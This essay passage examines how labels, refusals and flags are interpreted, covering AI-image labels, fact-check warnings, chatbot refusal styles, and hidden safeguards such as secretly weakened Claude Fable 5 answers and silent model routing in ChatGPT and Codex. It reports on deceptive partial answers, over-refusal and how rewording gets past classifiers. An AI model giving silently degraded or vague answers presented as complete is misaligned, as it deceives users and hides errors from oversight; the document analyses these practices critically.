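Viewers rarely know which row applies to the site they are using. A few prominent labels could make a system seem thorough even if it catches only 20% of risky content.

The average can also mislead people about the images they most need to worry about. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports that most platforms rely on users to disclose realistic AI content, and several also read metadata. Someone trying to deceive people will not disclose anything and can easily remove the metadata.

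Suppose that 30 of the 300 AI-made images are deliberate fakes, and the site labels only three of them. It labels 177 of the other 270, so it still labels 60% of the AI-made images overall. Before a viewer checks for a label, the chance that an image is a deliberate fake is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. If there is no label, the chance is 27 in 820, or 3.3%. The missing label makes the image less likely to be AI-made but slightly more likely to be a deliberate fake.

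A missing label makes an image less likely to be of a particular kind only if the site labels that kind more often than it labels images overall. In this example, the site labels 18% of all images, so a missing label makes a deliberate fake less likely only if the site labels more than 18% of deliberate fakes.

### Unflagged false news

Fact-checking labels raised the same problem before AI images were common. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) proposed that putting warnings on some false headlines makes people believe headlines without warnings more. They modeled a reader who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The reader does not know whether a headline without a warning passed a check or was never checked. Because it may have passed, the reader should believe it somewhat more.

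In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans saw 12 true and 12 false headlines. For one group, six of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time. The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. It raised the perceived accuracy of headlines without a warning by 0.011, whether true or false.

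The second experiment used a much more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. In it, 1,568 people who were willing to share political content online said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, half of them false. One group saw the stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines. Another also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
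|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

People considered sharing 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines when others carried "FALSE" stamps, compared with 29.8% when none did. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, half of all headlines were false but only 4 of the 20 unstamped ones were, so the stamps raised the chance that an unstamped headline was true from 50% to 80%. Participants therefore had good reason to trust unstamped headlines more on average, although this was a mistake for the false ones, which they could not identify. A rise of a few percentage points in willingness to share does not look like an overreaction, although willingness to share is not a direct measure of belief.

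The clearest mistake some participants made was about what a missing stamp meant. The instructions explained that an unstamped headline might be true or might be unchecked, but 38.3% of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps said afterwards that unstamped headlines had passed a check. This mistake could be more serious outside an experiment, because fact-checkers reach only a small share of false stories and take time to do it. A new story may lack a warning only because they haven't reached it yet. Facebook took more than three days to add its warning, according to a leaked 2017 email cited by Pennycook and colleagues.

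### Unlabeled images

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) looked for the same effect with AI labels. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or altered images. A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

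Labels lowered these ratings by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two wordings did not differ significantly. Ratings of unlabeled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise was statistically significant for real photographs (0.024) but not for AI images (0.011). The difference between the two rises was not significant either, so the study does not establish that labels make unlabeled AI images more believable. It doesn't rule this out, because it had too few participants to measure such a small effect well.

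Some extra belief in unlabeled images was also justified here, because three of the nine unlabeled images in the groups with labels were AI-made, compared with six of twelve in the control group. If belief rose mostly for real photographs, people had become slightly more accurate about them.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when labels do more good than harm. Suppose that a label lowers belief in a fake by *w*, that the labels on other items raise belief in an unlabeled fake by *u*, and that a site labels a share *c* of fakes. Labels then reduce belief in fakes on average if

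*c* > *u* / (*u* + *w*)

The break-even share is about 26% in the first headline experiment and 32% for sharing in the second. Using Pawelczyk and colleagues' estimates for AI images, it is about 11%, though that figure is very rough because *u* is uncertain. The formula also treats *u* as fixed, but people who knew that a site labeled few fakes would have less reason to trust the unlabeled ones. Between half and three quarters of the fakes in these experiments carried a label, so the results can't show how people respond when only a tenth do.

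Even perfect AI labels wouldn't stop real images from misleading people. A real photograph of an old flood can illustrate a false claim about a new one, and it should carry no AI label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people true and false claims, each with a real or AI-generated image. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images but made people more likely to believe false claims with real images. People were also more reluctant to believe true claims with labeled AI images. They seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim, although it only describes where the image came from.

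### Marking genuine or unchecked items

One remedy is to label items that pass a check as well as those that fail. When Pennycook and colleagues added "TRUE" stamps, people were slightly less willing to share unstamped false headlines than when there were no stamps at all. The share who thought unstamped headlines had passed a check fell from 38.3% to 16.0%. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a similar label for images, such as "Human-made".

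This remedy disadvantages honest people whose work nobody has checked. Willingness to share unstamped true headlines fell from 40.9% to 35.2%. With images, it would disadvantage photographers whose cameras don't record a signed history, and anyone whose file lost its metadata on the way to the platform. A "Human-made" label could also make people more likely to judge whether an image is true by how it was made, since the old flood photograph would qualify for the label.

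Marking items "Not checked" seems gentler, because it makes no claim about whether they are genuine, but none of these experiments tested such a mark. In the second headline experiment, more than a third of participants misread the missing stamp despite the instructions, which suggests that a general explanation at the start is not enough. A reminder on each item might work better, but on the site in the earlier example it would have to appear on 820 of every 1,000 images, and people would probably soon stop noticing it.

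The words would also have to be true. "Not checked" is accurate for a story that no fact-checker has read, but not for an unlabeled image on a platform that scans every upload, because the software has checked that image and found nothing. The site in the example could accurately say, "We found no sign of AI, but our checks miss about 4 in 10 AI images." For an image without metadata, a platform that uses no detector could say, "We have no information about where this image came from."

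A menu is a reasonable place for these messages, but only people who think to look will see them. A platform could also show them when someone is about to share an unlabeled news image. That would interrupt far fewer people, and it would reach them when a false belief is about to spread. An experiment could compare showing the message at sharing with a permanent mark and with no message, and measure whether people shared fewer fakes without also sharing fewer genuine photographs.

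Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend labeling more AI images, which would leave fewer fakes unlabeled. More labeling would also give people better reason to trust any image without a label, so the remaining fakes might be more convincing. If a site raised the share of AI images it labels from 60% to 90%, the number left unlabeled in the example would fall from 120 to 30. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but if the extra labels went mainly to images whose makers were willing to disclose that they used AI, most of the remaining 30 could be deliberate fakes.

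## Refusals and partial answers as expressions of suspicion

A chatbot that declines a request as dangerous has flagged it, often without explanation. A reply such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" doesn't show whether the refusal comes from a general rule or from suspicion of the user.

### Four things a refusal can mean

| Meaning | Example | What an innocent person can usefully do |
|---|---|---|
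| The topic is barred | The system gives nobody instructions for making a nerve agent | Look elsewhere, since rewording won't help |
| This request looks risky | A question about locks resembles ones that burglars might ask | Explain the purpose or ask for less detail |
| You look risky | Several of the person's recent requests set off a classifier | Ask for a review or prove who they are |
| The system cannot tell | The same request could be defensive or criminal | Supply the missing context |

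A refusal can mean that a topic is barred for everyone, in which case it expresses no suspicion of the person asking. It can also mean that the system is unsure of the person's intent. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a developer might ask in order to fix a program and an attacker in order to break into one. If the system gives both a bare refusal, the honest developer can't know that more context might have helped.

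People tend to guess at the reason for a refusal when none is given. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people about refusals in mental health conversations with chatbots, then interviewed six users and ten professionals. The users often took a refusal as a sign of whether they had done something wrong. One had mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. The chatbot was probably applying a rule about medical advice, but he began to worry about what would happen to what he had told it.

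Six users are too few to show how common this reaction is, but the wording of refusals may encourage it. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analyzed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they express moral judgment despite their apologetic openings.

### How people react to different refusals

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of chatbot denial: brief with no reason given, factual, diverting and opinionated. One study covered tasks the chatbot was technically unable to do, and the other covered requests its policies prohibited. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant, and they generally liked the diverting style.

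In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of responses on 480 people. Each person judged eight requests paired with prewritten responses, for a total of 3,840 pairs. The requests looked harmless, and a short description supplied a motive. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a light-hearted book, or as someone who wanted to offend people with them. The response was either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of something related, or "partial compliance", a general answer without usable details.

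People liked the full answer best, whatever their motive. Partial compliance lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again, but by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave a reason or offered an alternative fell between partial compliance and flat refusal, and people rated those with a reason slightly higher than those with an alternative.

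The motive made almost no difference to the ratings. Whether the response matched what the participant had expected predicted them much better. Zheng and colleagues conclude that designers should concentrate on writing thoughtful refusals instead of detecting intent, but this goes further than their evidence. The participants were playing roles, and the researchers could not confirm that they stayed in them. The ratings also measure how a response feels to the person who asked, not the harm it does, which depends on what that person does next. Zheng and colleagues accept that detecting intent accurately would still help direct refusals at the right people.

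In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) studied people's own requests using nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users see answers from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. A classifier sorted the answers by type.

| Type of response | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% |
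| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% | 46% |
| Refusal for ethical reasons | 8% | 51% |

Users were more forgiving of ethical refusals when the request was clearly sensitive, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

The gap between 8% and 16% gives companies a reason to say a system can't answer when their policy is not to let it. Tang and colleagues interviewed a user who praised the companion chatbot Replika for replying, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." If the company has barred the topic, that reply is false, and a user who believes it may try again later, expecting the chatbot to have learned.

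### A scale from full answer to refusal

There are several options between answering fully and refusing.

| Response | Effect on an innocent person | Effect on someone planning harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | None | Gets everything they asked for |
| General answer | Loses the details | Gets background but no instructions |
| Extra check before answering | Waits | Waits, and may get nothing |
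| Offer of another model | Gets less capable help | Gets less capable help |
| Refusal | Gets nothing | Gets nothing from this system |

This resembles a graded warning in which the system itself carries out the action for each level. The order is only approximate because the options solve different problems. An extra check is useful when it could settle the doubt, while a general answer limits the damage when the system cannot settle it.

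The best choice depends on both the probability of misuse and how bad misuse would be. Suppose that a full answer does harm *H* if the person misuses it, and a general answer does a smaller harm *h*. Refusing an innocent person costs *L*, and giving them only a general answer costs *l*. If *p* is the probability of misuse, the general answer is the cheapest of the three when

*l* / (*H* − *h*) < *p* / (1 − *p*) < (*L* − *l*) / *h*

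If *H* = 9, *L* = 1, *h* = 1 and *l* = 0.3, a system that can only answer fully or refuse should refuse when the chance of misuse is above 10%. If it can also give a general answer, it should answer fully below about 4%, give the general answer between 4% and 41%, and refuse above that. Many innocent people then get a general answer instead of a refusal, and some risky requests no longer get a full answer. But the benefit depends on the general answer being fairly safe. If its harm, *h*, were 5 instead of 1, it would be the best choice only between about 7% and 12%.

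OpenAI's *Safety checks*, part of its documentation for developers, describes a scale of this kind. If a user might be breaking OpenAI's rules, the company may delay a response while it runs more checks, which it calls an "initial, lower-consequence intervention". After a "high confidence" violation, it blocks that user's identifier from its models completely. As of November 2026, it could not unblock an individual identifier. This is a severe response to a probable violation, since even at 99% confidence, one in a hundred of these blocks would be a mistake.

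### Safe completions

OpenAI also trains its models to give responses between a full answer and a refusal. Older safety training taught a model to classify requests as safe or unsafe, then answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that decision could depend on a request's wording. OpenAI's o3 model gave a detailed answer to a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but flatly refused a blunter request for the same information.

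The newer method, called safe completion, judges the answer instead of the request. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Training then scores each response from 0 to 1 on two measures and multiplies them:

reward = helpfulness × safety

For example, a detailed answer that scored 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety would earn 0.2 overall. A general answer that scored 0.6 and 1 would earn 0.6, and a flat refusal that scored 0.1 and 1 would earn 0.1. A completely unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. A refusal can earn a good score if it openly explains its reasons and offers something useful.

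Intent still counts in clear cases. Someone who announces a plan to blow up a building should get a refusal, even if they ask only for general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions. Outside reviewers judged both versions' responses to 2,000 real requests related to illegal behavior. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The safe-completion version's failures were also milder, with a third fewer responses rated clearly unsafe. Automatic grading of responses to about 9,000 requests gave similar results overall, though the safe-completion version was slightly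 less safe on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing.

OpenAI (2025) now includes safe completion in its Model Spec, the public rules for its models' behavior. Under these rules, models should follow instructions except in categories that require "refusal or safe completion".

### OpenAI's safety-check notices

Some flags concern a person's recent history as well as the current request, and OpenAI's notices about cybersecurity and biology have not always made clear whether a flag did. In June 2026, OpenAI listed an older notice, "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", and a newer one, "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time". If the system determined after these checks that it could not respond safely, the user saw "This content can't be shown".

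The older notice suggests that the person looks risky. The newer one describes a delay without implying anything about the person, which suits a system that must often be wrong. But it can point to the wrong cause. OpenAI explained at the time that many potentially risky requests from an account could trigger temporary checks on all its requests, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. Someone who asked for a soup recipe might then read that "this request" needed a safety check, and waste time rewording it. A more accurate notice would be "We're temporarily checking all your requests because of several recent ones about cybersecurity."

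Some misuse takes place over many requests, so it makes sense to look at accounts as well as single requests. *Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that OpenAI and outside experts concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of work with an AI system. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of prolonged misuse rather than trying to block every question that sounds dangerous.

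However, "multiple flags" can be much weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the classifier from the earlier screening example checks requests, and 1% of users are dangerous. One flag raises the probability that a user is dangerous to 16%, and a flag on a second request would raise it to 78% if the classifier's mistakes were independent. But a security engineer's requests resemble one another, so a classifier that wrongly flags the first will probably wrongly flag the second, and the second flag adds little evidence. People who ask more questions also collect more flags, even if every request is harmless.

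OpenAI states on the help page that seeing a notice does not by itself mean it has determined that someone broke its rules. The notices quoted there did not include this clarification, so people who never looked up the notice would have missed it.

By the end of July 2026, OpenAI had shortened its page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. The page kept the clarification but no longer quoted the notices or mentioned account-level checks. It also left out the option of retrying with a faster, less capable model that skipped the extra check, a switch OpenAI had promised not to make without telling users. OpenAI may still check accounts, but these omissions make it harder for users to find out why a check is happening.

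Developers who build on OpenAI's models get more detail. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns them that they may temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, and that legitimate security work may occasionally set off the safeguards. If a developer's product doesn't give each user a separate identifier, one customer's requests can cause the whole organization to lose access.

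### When a partial answer looks complete

A general answer is honest if the person knows that something is missing. GPT-5's response to the question about igniting fireworks material makes the omission clear by opening with a list of the details it won't provide, then points to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

Zheng and colleagues tested a form of partial compliance that doesn't tell users an answer has been withheld. They define it as "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and write that it creates "an illusion of compliance". Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and gets only general advice about fresh air, could conclude that no particular mixture is a problem. Like a missing label, a missing detail can look like evidence that there was nothing to report. An unannounced partial answer is also a silent action, as was the hidden safeguard in Anthropic's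 Claude Fable 5.

Participants in the experiment did not seem to mind these evasive responses, and rated them as more transparent than flat refusals, even though a flat refusal makes it obvious that the system has refused. People can't object to an omission they haven't noticed, so ratings collected straight after an answer are a poor way to detect this harm. The reviewers in OpenAI's study had a better chance of spotting gaps because they saw two responses side by side, but a user normally sees one.

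Experienced users may learn to recognize evasion and resent it. One person told Tang and colleagues that soft refusals, which change the subject, can feel gentler to newcomers but are "camouflaged" to people who keep using the chatbot. She preferred hard refusals because "they're easy to identify".

An open refusal shows a dangerous person where the limit is, so they can try to get around it. This is the best argument for vagueness, but it applies to flat refusals too, and saying that an answer leaves out quantities doesn't reveal them. Openness may not reduce goodwill much either. In Pasch's data, answers with an open ethical disclaimer won about as often as ordinary ones. But that group mixes partial answers with hypothetical and cautiously worded ones, so the data doesn't show how people react to being told that an answer is incomplete.

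Researchers could test this by adding one sentence to the partial answers, such as "I've left out the quantities for safety reasons", and then asking people what the answer had omitted. A system could also keep its refusal explicit and make it more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that preserves the model's refusal while steering its response toward an explanation and constructive alternatives.

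### Is satisfaction the right measure?

Participants preferred full answers even when playing someone with bad intentions, so a designer who wanted only to maximize satisfaction would remove the safeguards. Satisfaction is more useful for comparing truthful ways of expressing the same decision.

First reactions can also differ from later ones. In the survey by Tang and colleagues, people rated the short-term psychological effect of refusals at 3.49 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, and the long-term effect at 4.07. These were mostly guesses about written scenarios, but one interviewee had himself been angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, and later decided that the advice had been right.

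A fuller evaluation would measure whether innocent people finished their task, whether they knew what the answer had left out, and how much useful help people with harmful aims received. Of the studies here, OpenAI's comes closest because it measures safety and helpfulness separately, but it doesn't measure whether people knew what was missing.

### What a refused person needs to contest a mistake

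To challenge a flag, a person needs to know which request caused it, which rule it involved, what has happened to their access, and who can reverse the decision. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a 2026 forum post, a developer describes getting a warning roughly a day after using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a tool for exporting account records. The developer appealed and lost, and the reply did not identify the prompt, the policy or anything to avoid in future. This is only the developer's account, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for the warning, but people can't change their behavior in response to even a justified warning if they don't know what it was for.

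For a single refusal, a clarifying question may be enough. Users in the study by Tang and colleagues wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing. But people can lie about their motives, and Zheng and colleagues found that models often answered fully when a request came with an innocent one. Clarifying questions therefore suit requests where misuse would do limited harm.

When the possible harm is greater, a company may want proof of identity. OpenAI offers approved security professionals fewer refusals, but individual applicants need a paid plan and a physical security key. If verification fails, support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Innocent people flagged by the classifier therefore bear some of the burden of its false alarms.

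Account restrictions call for a proper review. OpenAI lets people appeal enforcement decisions such as bans. For a single blocked response, users can click a thumbs-down button, which sends feedback but doesn't guarantee a review. If the system repeatedly blocks a harmless request, OpenAI asks users to contact support with the exact message, the time and, if available, the request ID. A "Report a mistake" button could attach most of these details automatically.

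Companies have some reason to keep explanations short, because details about what triggered a classifier would help people evade it. But naming the request and the general rule reveals little, since the person already knows what they typed. The company can still withhold the score, the threshold and the classifier's methods. "We don't answer this for anyone" and "We couldn't tell whether this system is yours" are nearly as short as "I can't help with that", and they give an innocent person some idea of what to do next.

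## Acting on a flag without telling the person

When a system refuses openly, people know it has declined to help, even if it gives no reason. If it acts on a flag silently, they see what looks like an ordinary answer, or a post that seems to have reached its usual audience. They then don't know there is anything to appeal if the flag was a mistake.

### What a system can do silently

| Silent action | What changes | What the person might notice |
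|---|---|---|
| Reduced distribution | The platform shows a post to fewer people | Fewer views, which also happens by chance |
| Switching | A different model answers, often a less capable one | A change in speed or style |
| Weakening | The chosen model gives a worse answer | An error or gap that looks like an ordinary mistake |

Demotion, or reduced distribution, means fewer people see a post, but the post itself is unchanged. If the system switches to another model, the person still gets the best answer that model can produce. A deliberately weakened answer is more dangerous to rely on, because it appears under the name of the model the person chose, and they may build on its mistakes.

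A company can hide its policy, the fact that it has applied the policy to someone, or its reason for doing so. For example, a forum might publish a rule that it demotes suspected spam but never tell members when it demotes their posts. Members could decide whether to accept the rule, but if a post got no replies, they couldn't tell whether the forum had demoted it. If the forum told them about a demotion without giving a reason, they could appeal but would have to guess what to argue.

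### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with some safeguards visible to users and one hidden from them. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. The same happened with suspected distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one.

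Anthropic treated requests about frontier AI development differently. These included designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Fable 5 still answered them, but Anthropic made its answers less effective without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original description from the system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. It lists three example methods:

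- prompt modification, or changing the text that the model receives
- steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behavior by training a small number of weights

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It published the policy on page 13 of a 319-page document, but did not disclose when it was applying the policy.

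Several news accounts confuse the hidden safeguard with the visible ones. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says Fable 5 silently defaulted to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also reports quiet rerouting and says the documentation did not disclose it. Both are wrong about the original system, which did not switch models for these requests and whose policy Anthropic had disclosed. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the two mechanisms correctly.

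The difference matters to anyone checking their own work. Someone who learns that Opus 4.8 wrote an answer can look up how well that model does on similar tasks. They couldn't do this for a weakened Fable 5, because nobody outside Anthropic had tested it. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. A user would have struggled to tell such failures from ordinary mistakes.

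Anthropic reversed the decision on June 10, after a day of heavy criticism, and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but made it visible. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests about frontier AI development, with a notice each time. For developers using the programming interface (API), the system would block the request and return the general category of the problem, unless they had set up a fallback model.

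### The argument for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic explained its original choice in a statement from its developer account, ClaudeDevs, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. The argument has four steps:

1. People can probe a visible safeguard, by trying different requests and seeing which ones set it off.
2. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, meaning hard to get around.
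3. Making it robust takes time, and until the classifiers improve, it also means more false alarms.
4. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, so the company can release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

Anthropic did not explain why robustness causes false alarms. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a visible downgrade gives everyone an "oracle", a way to test what the classifier catches, so the company has to block a much wider range of requests to compensate.

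Suppose a classifier misses 10% of the ways to word a forbidden request, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 20 wordings has an 88% chance of getting at least one past it. To cut that chance to 10%, the classifier could miss only about 0.5% of wordings. Unless the classifier improves, the company would have to lower the threshold for flagging a long way, which would flag many more harmless requests.

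If the safeguard is hidden, the same person still gets about two full answers in 20 attempts but isn't told which two. The argument for hiding it therefore depends on the person being unable to tell a full answer from a weakened one. That is plausible for advice that would take months to test, but less so for code, which a well-funded laboratory can run, time and compare with other models' output. A student with one account and a deadline is less likely to notice, so the safeguard may be better hidden from innocent users than from the rivals it is meant to stop.

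Companies can also discourage probing without hiding the safeguard. They can treat twenty flagged versions of one request as evidence about an account, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom account bans are almost useless. Companies can also charge for each attempt. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for later models, the company charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, including requests flagged for frontier AI development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Innocent people therefore pay for some false alarms, though Anthropic says it charges only in the categories with its lowest false-alarm rates.

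The last step also relies on the release date being fixed. Anthropic already had a visible way to handle cybersecurity and biology requests, and it built one for AI development within days of the complaints, though this caused more false alarms. It could also have released the model later, with a better classifier. Hiding the safeguard let Anthropic avoid both the false alarms and the delay, but it shifted the burden to people who couldn't tell they were affected.

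### What silence costs innocent users

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that Anthropic has the right to restrict its model and calls the visible safeguards frustrating but consistent. But he objects to a model that becomes less intelligent "without notifying me", which he calls "categorically misaligned".

Hidden mistakes are also harder for the company to correct. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release and getting a visible downgrade to the older model. The mistake was obvious, and the question soon got a normal answer. If Fable 5 had instead given a slightly worse explanation of proteins, nobody would have known that a classifier was involved. Anthropic now asks users to report mistaken flags, which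 it says helps it tune its classifiers, but users can't report a flag that is hidden from them.

Anthropic could still have measured some errors itself by reviewing a sample of flagged requests. But reviewers would often struggle to tell whether a question about training systems came from a competitor or a graduate student, which the person who asked usually knows.

The estimate of 0.03% is the share of all traffic the hidden safeguard affected, including both correct and mistaken flags, so it does not show how often the safeguard was wrong. If one request in 10,000 was an attempt to build a competing frontier model, and the safeguard caught every one, two thirds of its flags would still have been mistakes.

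The rate can also be high for a few people even when the average is low. If the affected organizations produced 1% of all traffic, for example, the safeguard would have weakened about 3% of their requests.

How much a user should suspect a poor answer depends on how often the safeguard weakens answers for people like them. Suppose that Fable 5 gives a poor answer to 5% of requests for ordinary reasons. If the safeguard weakens another 0.03% of answers, as it would for a typical user, the chance that a poor answer was deliberately weakened is about 0.6%. At an organization where the safeguard weakens 3% of answers, the chance is about 38%. Most users would have had little reason to worry, but people who build AI models would have had good reason, and neither group could find out which answers were affected.

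Mowshowitz thinks the worry does more harm than the safeguard. He argues that if people at half of all organizations wonder whether a strange answer is sabotage, that is much worse than openly downgrading ten times as many requests. He doesn't measure how many people did worry, but he points out that many users confidently claimed the true rate was far above 0.03%.

Even without the suspicion, visible mistakes may do less harm than hidden ones. If making a safeguard visible multiplies its false alarms by ten, hiding it is better for innocent users only if a hidden mistake harms them less than ten times as much as a visible one. Users who see that they were switched to Opus 4.8 have its answer and can look elsewhere for a better one, but after a hidden mistake they might spend days looking for a fault in their own code.

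Secretly weakening a model's answers also makes its test results misleading. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, and reports that 20.9% of attempts triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus 4.8 instead. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, the same underlying model without those safeguards, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Because the switches are visible, an outside tester can count them and analyze those attempts separately. If the safeguard had silently weakened the answers, the tester would have seen only a lower score.

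Mowshowitz partly defends Anthropic by arguing that every AI company already limits its models in ways users can't see, because training makes the models avoid some subjects and styles. But this training changes the model for everyone, so outside tests can reveal its effects. If a classifier weakens only the answers to flagged requests, particular people can get worse answers while the model's test scores stay high.

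### Switching models in ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI had faced similar complaints nine months earlier. In September 2025, ChatGPT users found that a different model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system" for sensitive and emotional topics. The system routed each message separately, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

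OpenAI had described this kind of routing in a blog post at the start of the month, but as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", The Decoder reported. "Sensitive and emotional topics" covers far more conversations than that. Someone who had read the post could reasonably have assumed that the routing did not apply to a cheerful chat.

*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) reports a pseudonymous user's test of this rerouting in 48 exchanges. In one pair, Lex asked ChatGPT to "distil" its last reply. The model Lex had selected answered a plain version of the request. When Lex added "That's amazing" and a pet name for the chatbot, a model labeled "gpt-5-chat-safety" answered instead. The two messages came at different points in the chat, and one person's conversations can't show how often this happened to others. But the exchanges show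 that the system could reroute a message with no sign of distress.

Letting users ask which model is active is weak notice because, like a label in a menu, it reaches only people who already suspect something. Users also could not turn the routing off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

OpenAI did have a reason to be discreet. A notice such as "We switched models because you seem distressed" could embarrass someone who was fine or further upset someone who was distressed. But a notice such as "A model designed for sensitive topics answered this message" would explain the change in tone without making a claim about the person's state of mind.

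The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, disclosed that OpenAI would route some high-risk cybersecurity traffic to a less capable model. A week later, a paying customer noticed that Codex had slowed down and felt different. The customer turned on detailed logging, found that GPT-5.2 was answering, and posted the evidence in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The switch happened again, even though the customer had verified their identity with OpenAI.

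OpenAI began rerouting flagged requests before it added notices for users. A participant in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* shared what appears to be OpenAI's own statement that it planned to add notifications throughout Codex. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the notices were in place by the end of April. Vaughan also describes dozens of reported false alarms from ordinary development work, and says that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests.

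| Case | Was the policy public? | Did the system tell the person when it acted? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT routing, September 2025 | Partly, as a measure for acute distress | Only if they asked which model was active |
| Codex routing, February 2026 | Yes, in the system card | Not at first |
| Fable 5, AI development requests, at release | Yes, in the system card | No |
| Fable 5, the same requests, after the reversal | Yes | Yes, every time |

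In each case the company had published something about its policy, but users were still angry when they learned how it worked. A sentence in a long technical document is poor notice for someone who has never opened it. The Codex customer at least had a log that showed which model was actually used. A log that showed only the model would not have revealed that Fable 5's answers had been weakened, because they did come from Fable 5.

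### Hidden demotion of posts

Social media users have long argued about platforms restricting posts without telling the author, a practice usually called "shadowbanning". The term covers hiding posts from search, leaving them out of recommendations or ranking them lower. Demotion is hard to detect because the audience varies so much from post to post. If someone's posts usually get between 200 and 2,000 views, a platform could halve the views of most of them and the counts would still fall within that range.

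Researchers have therefore looked for patterns across many accounts. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2021) checked more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for visibility limits. Twitter had denied shadowbanning and sometimes blamed bugs. The researchers found that limited accounts clustered among people who interacted with one another. Random bugs should have scattered them across the network, so the researchers concluded that such bugs were an unlikely explanation. Their method can't show why Twitter limited any particular account, or whether it was right to.

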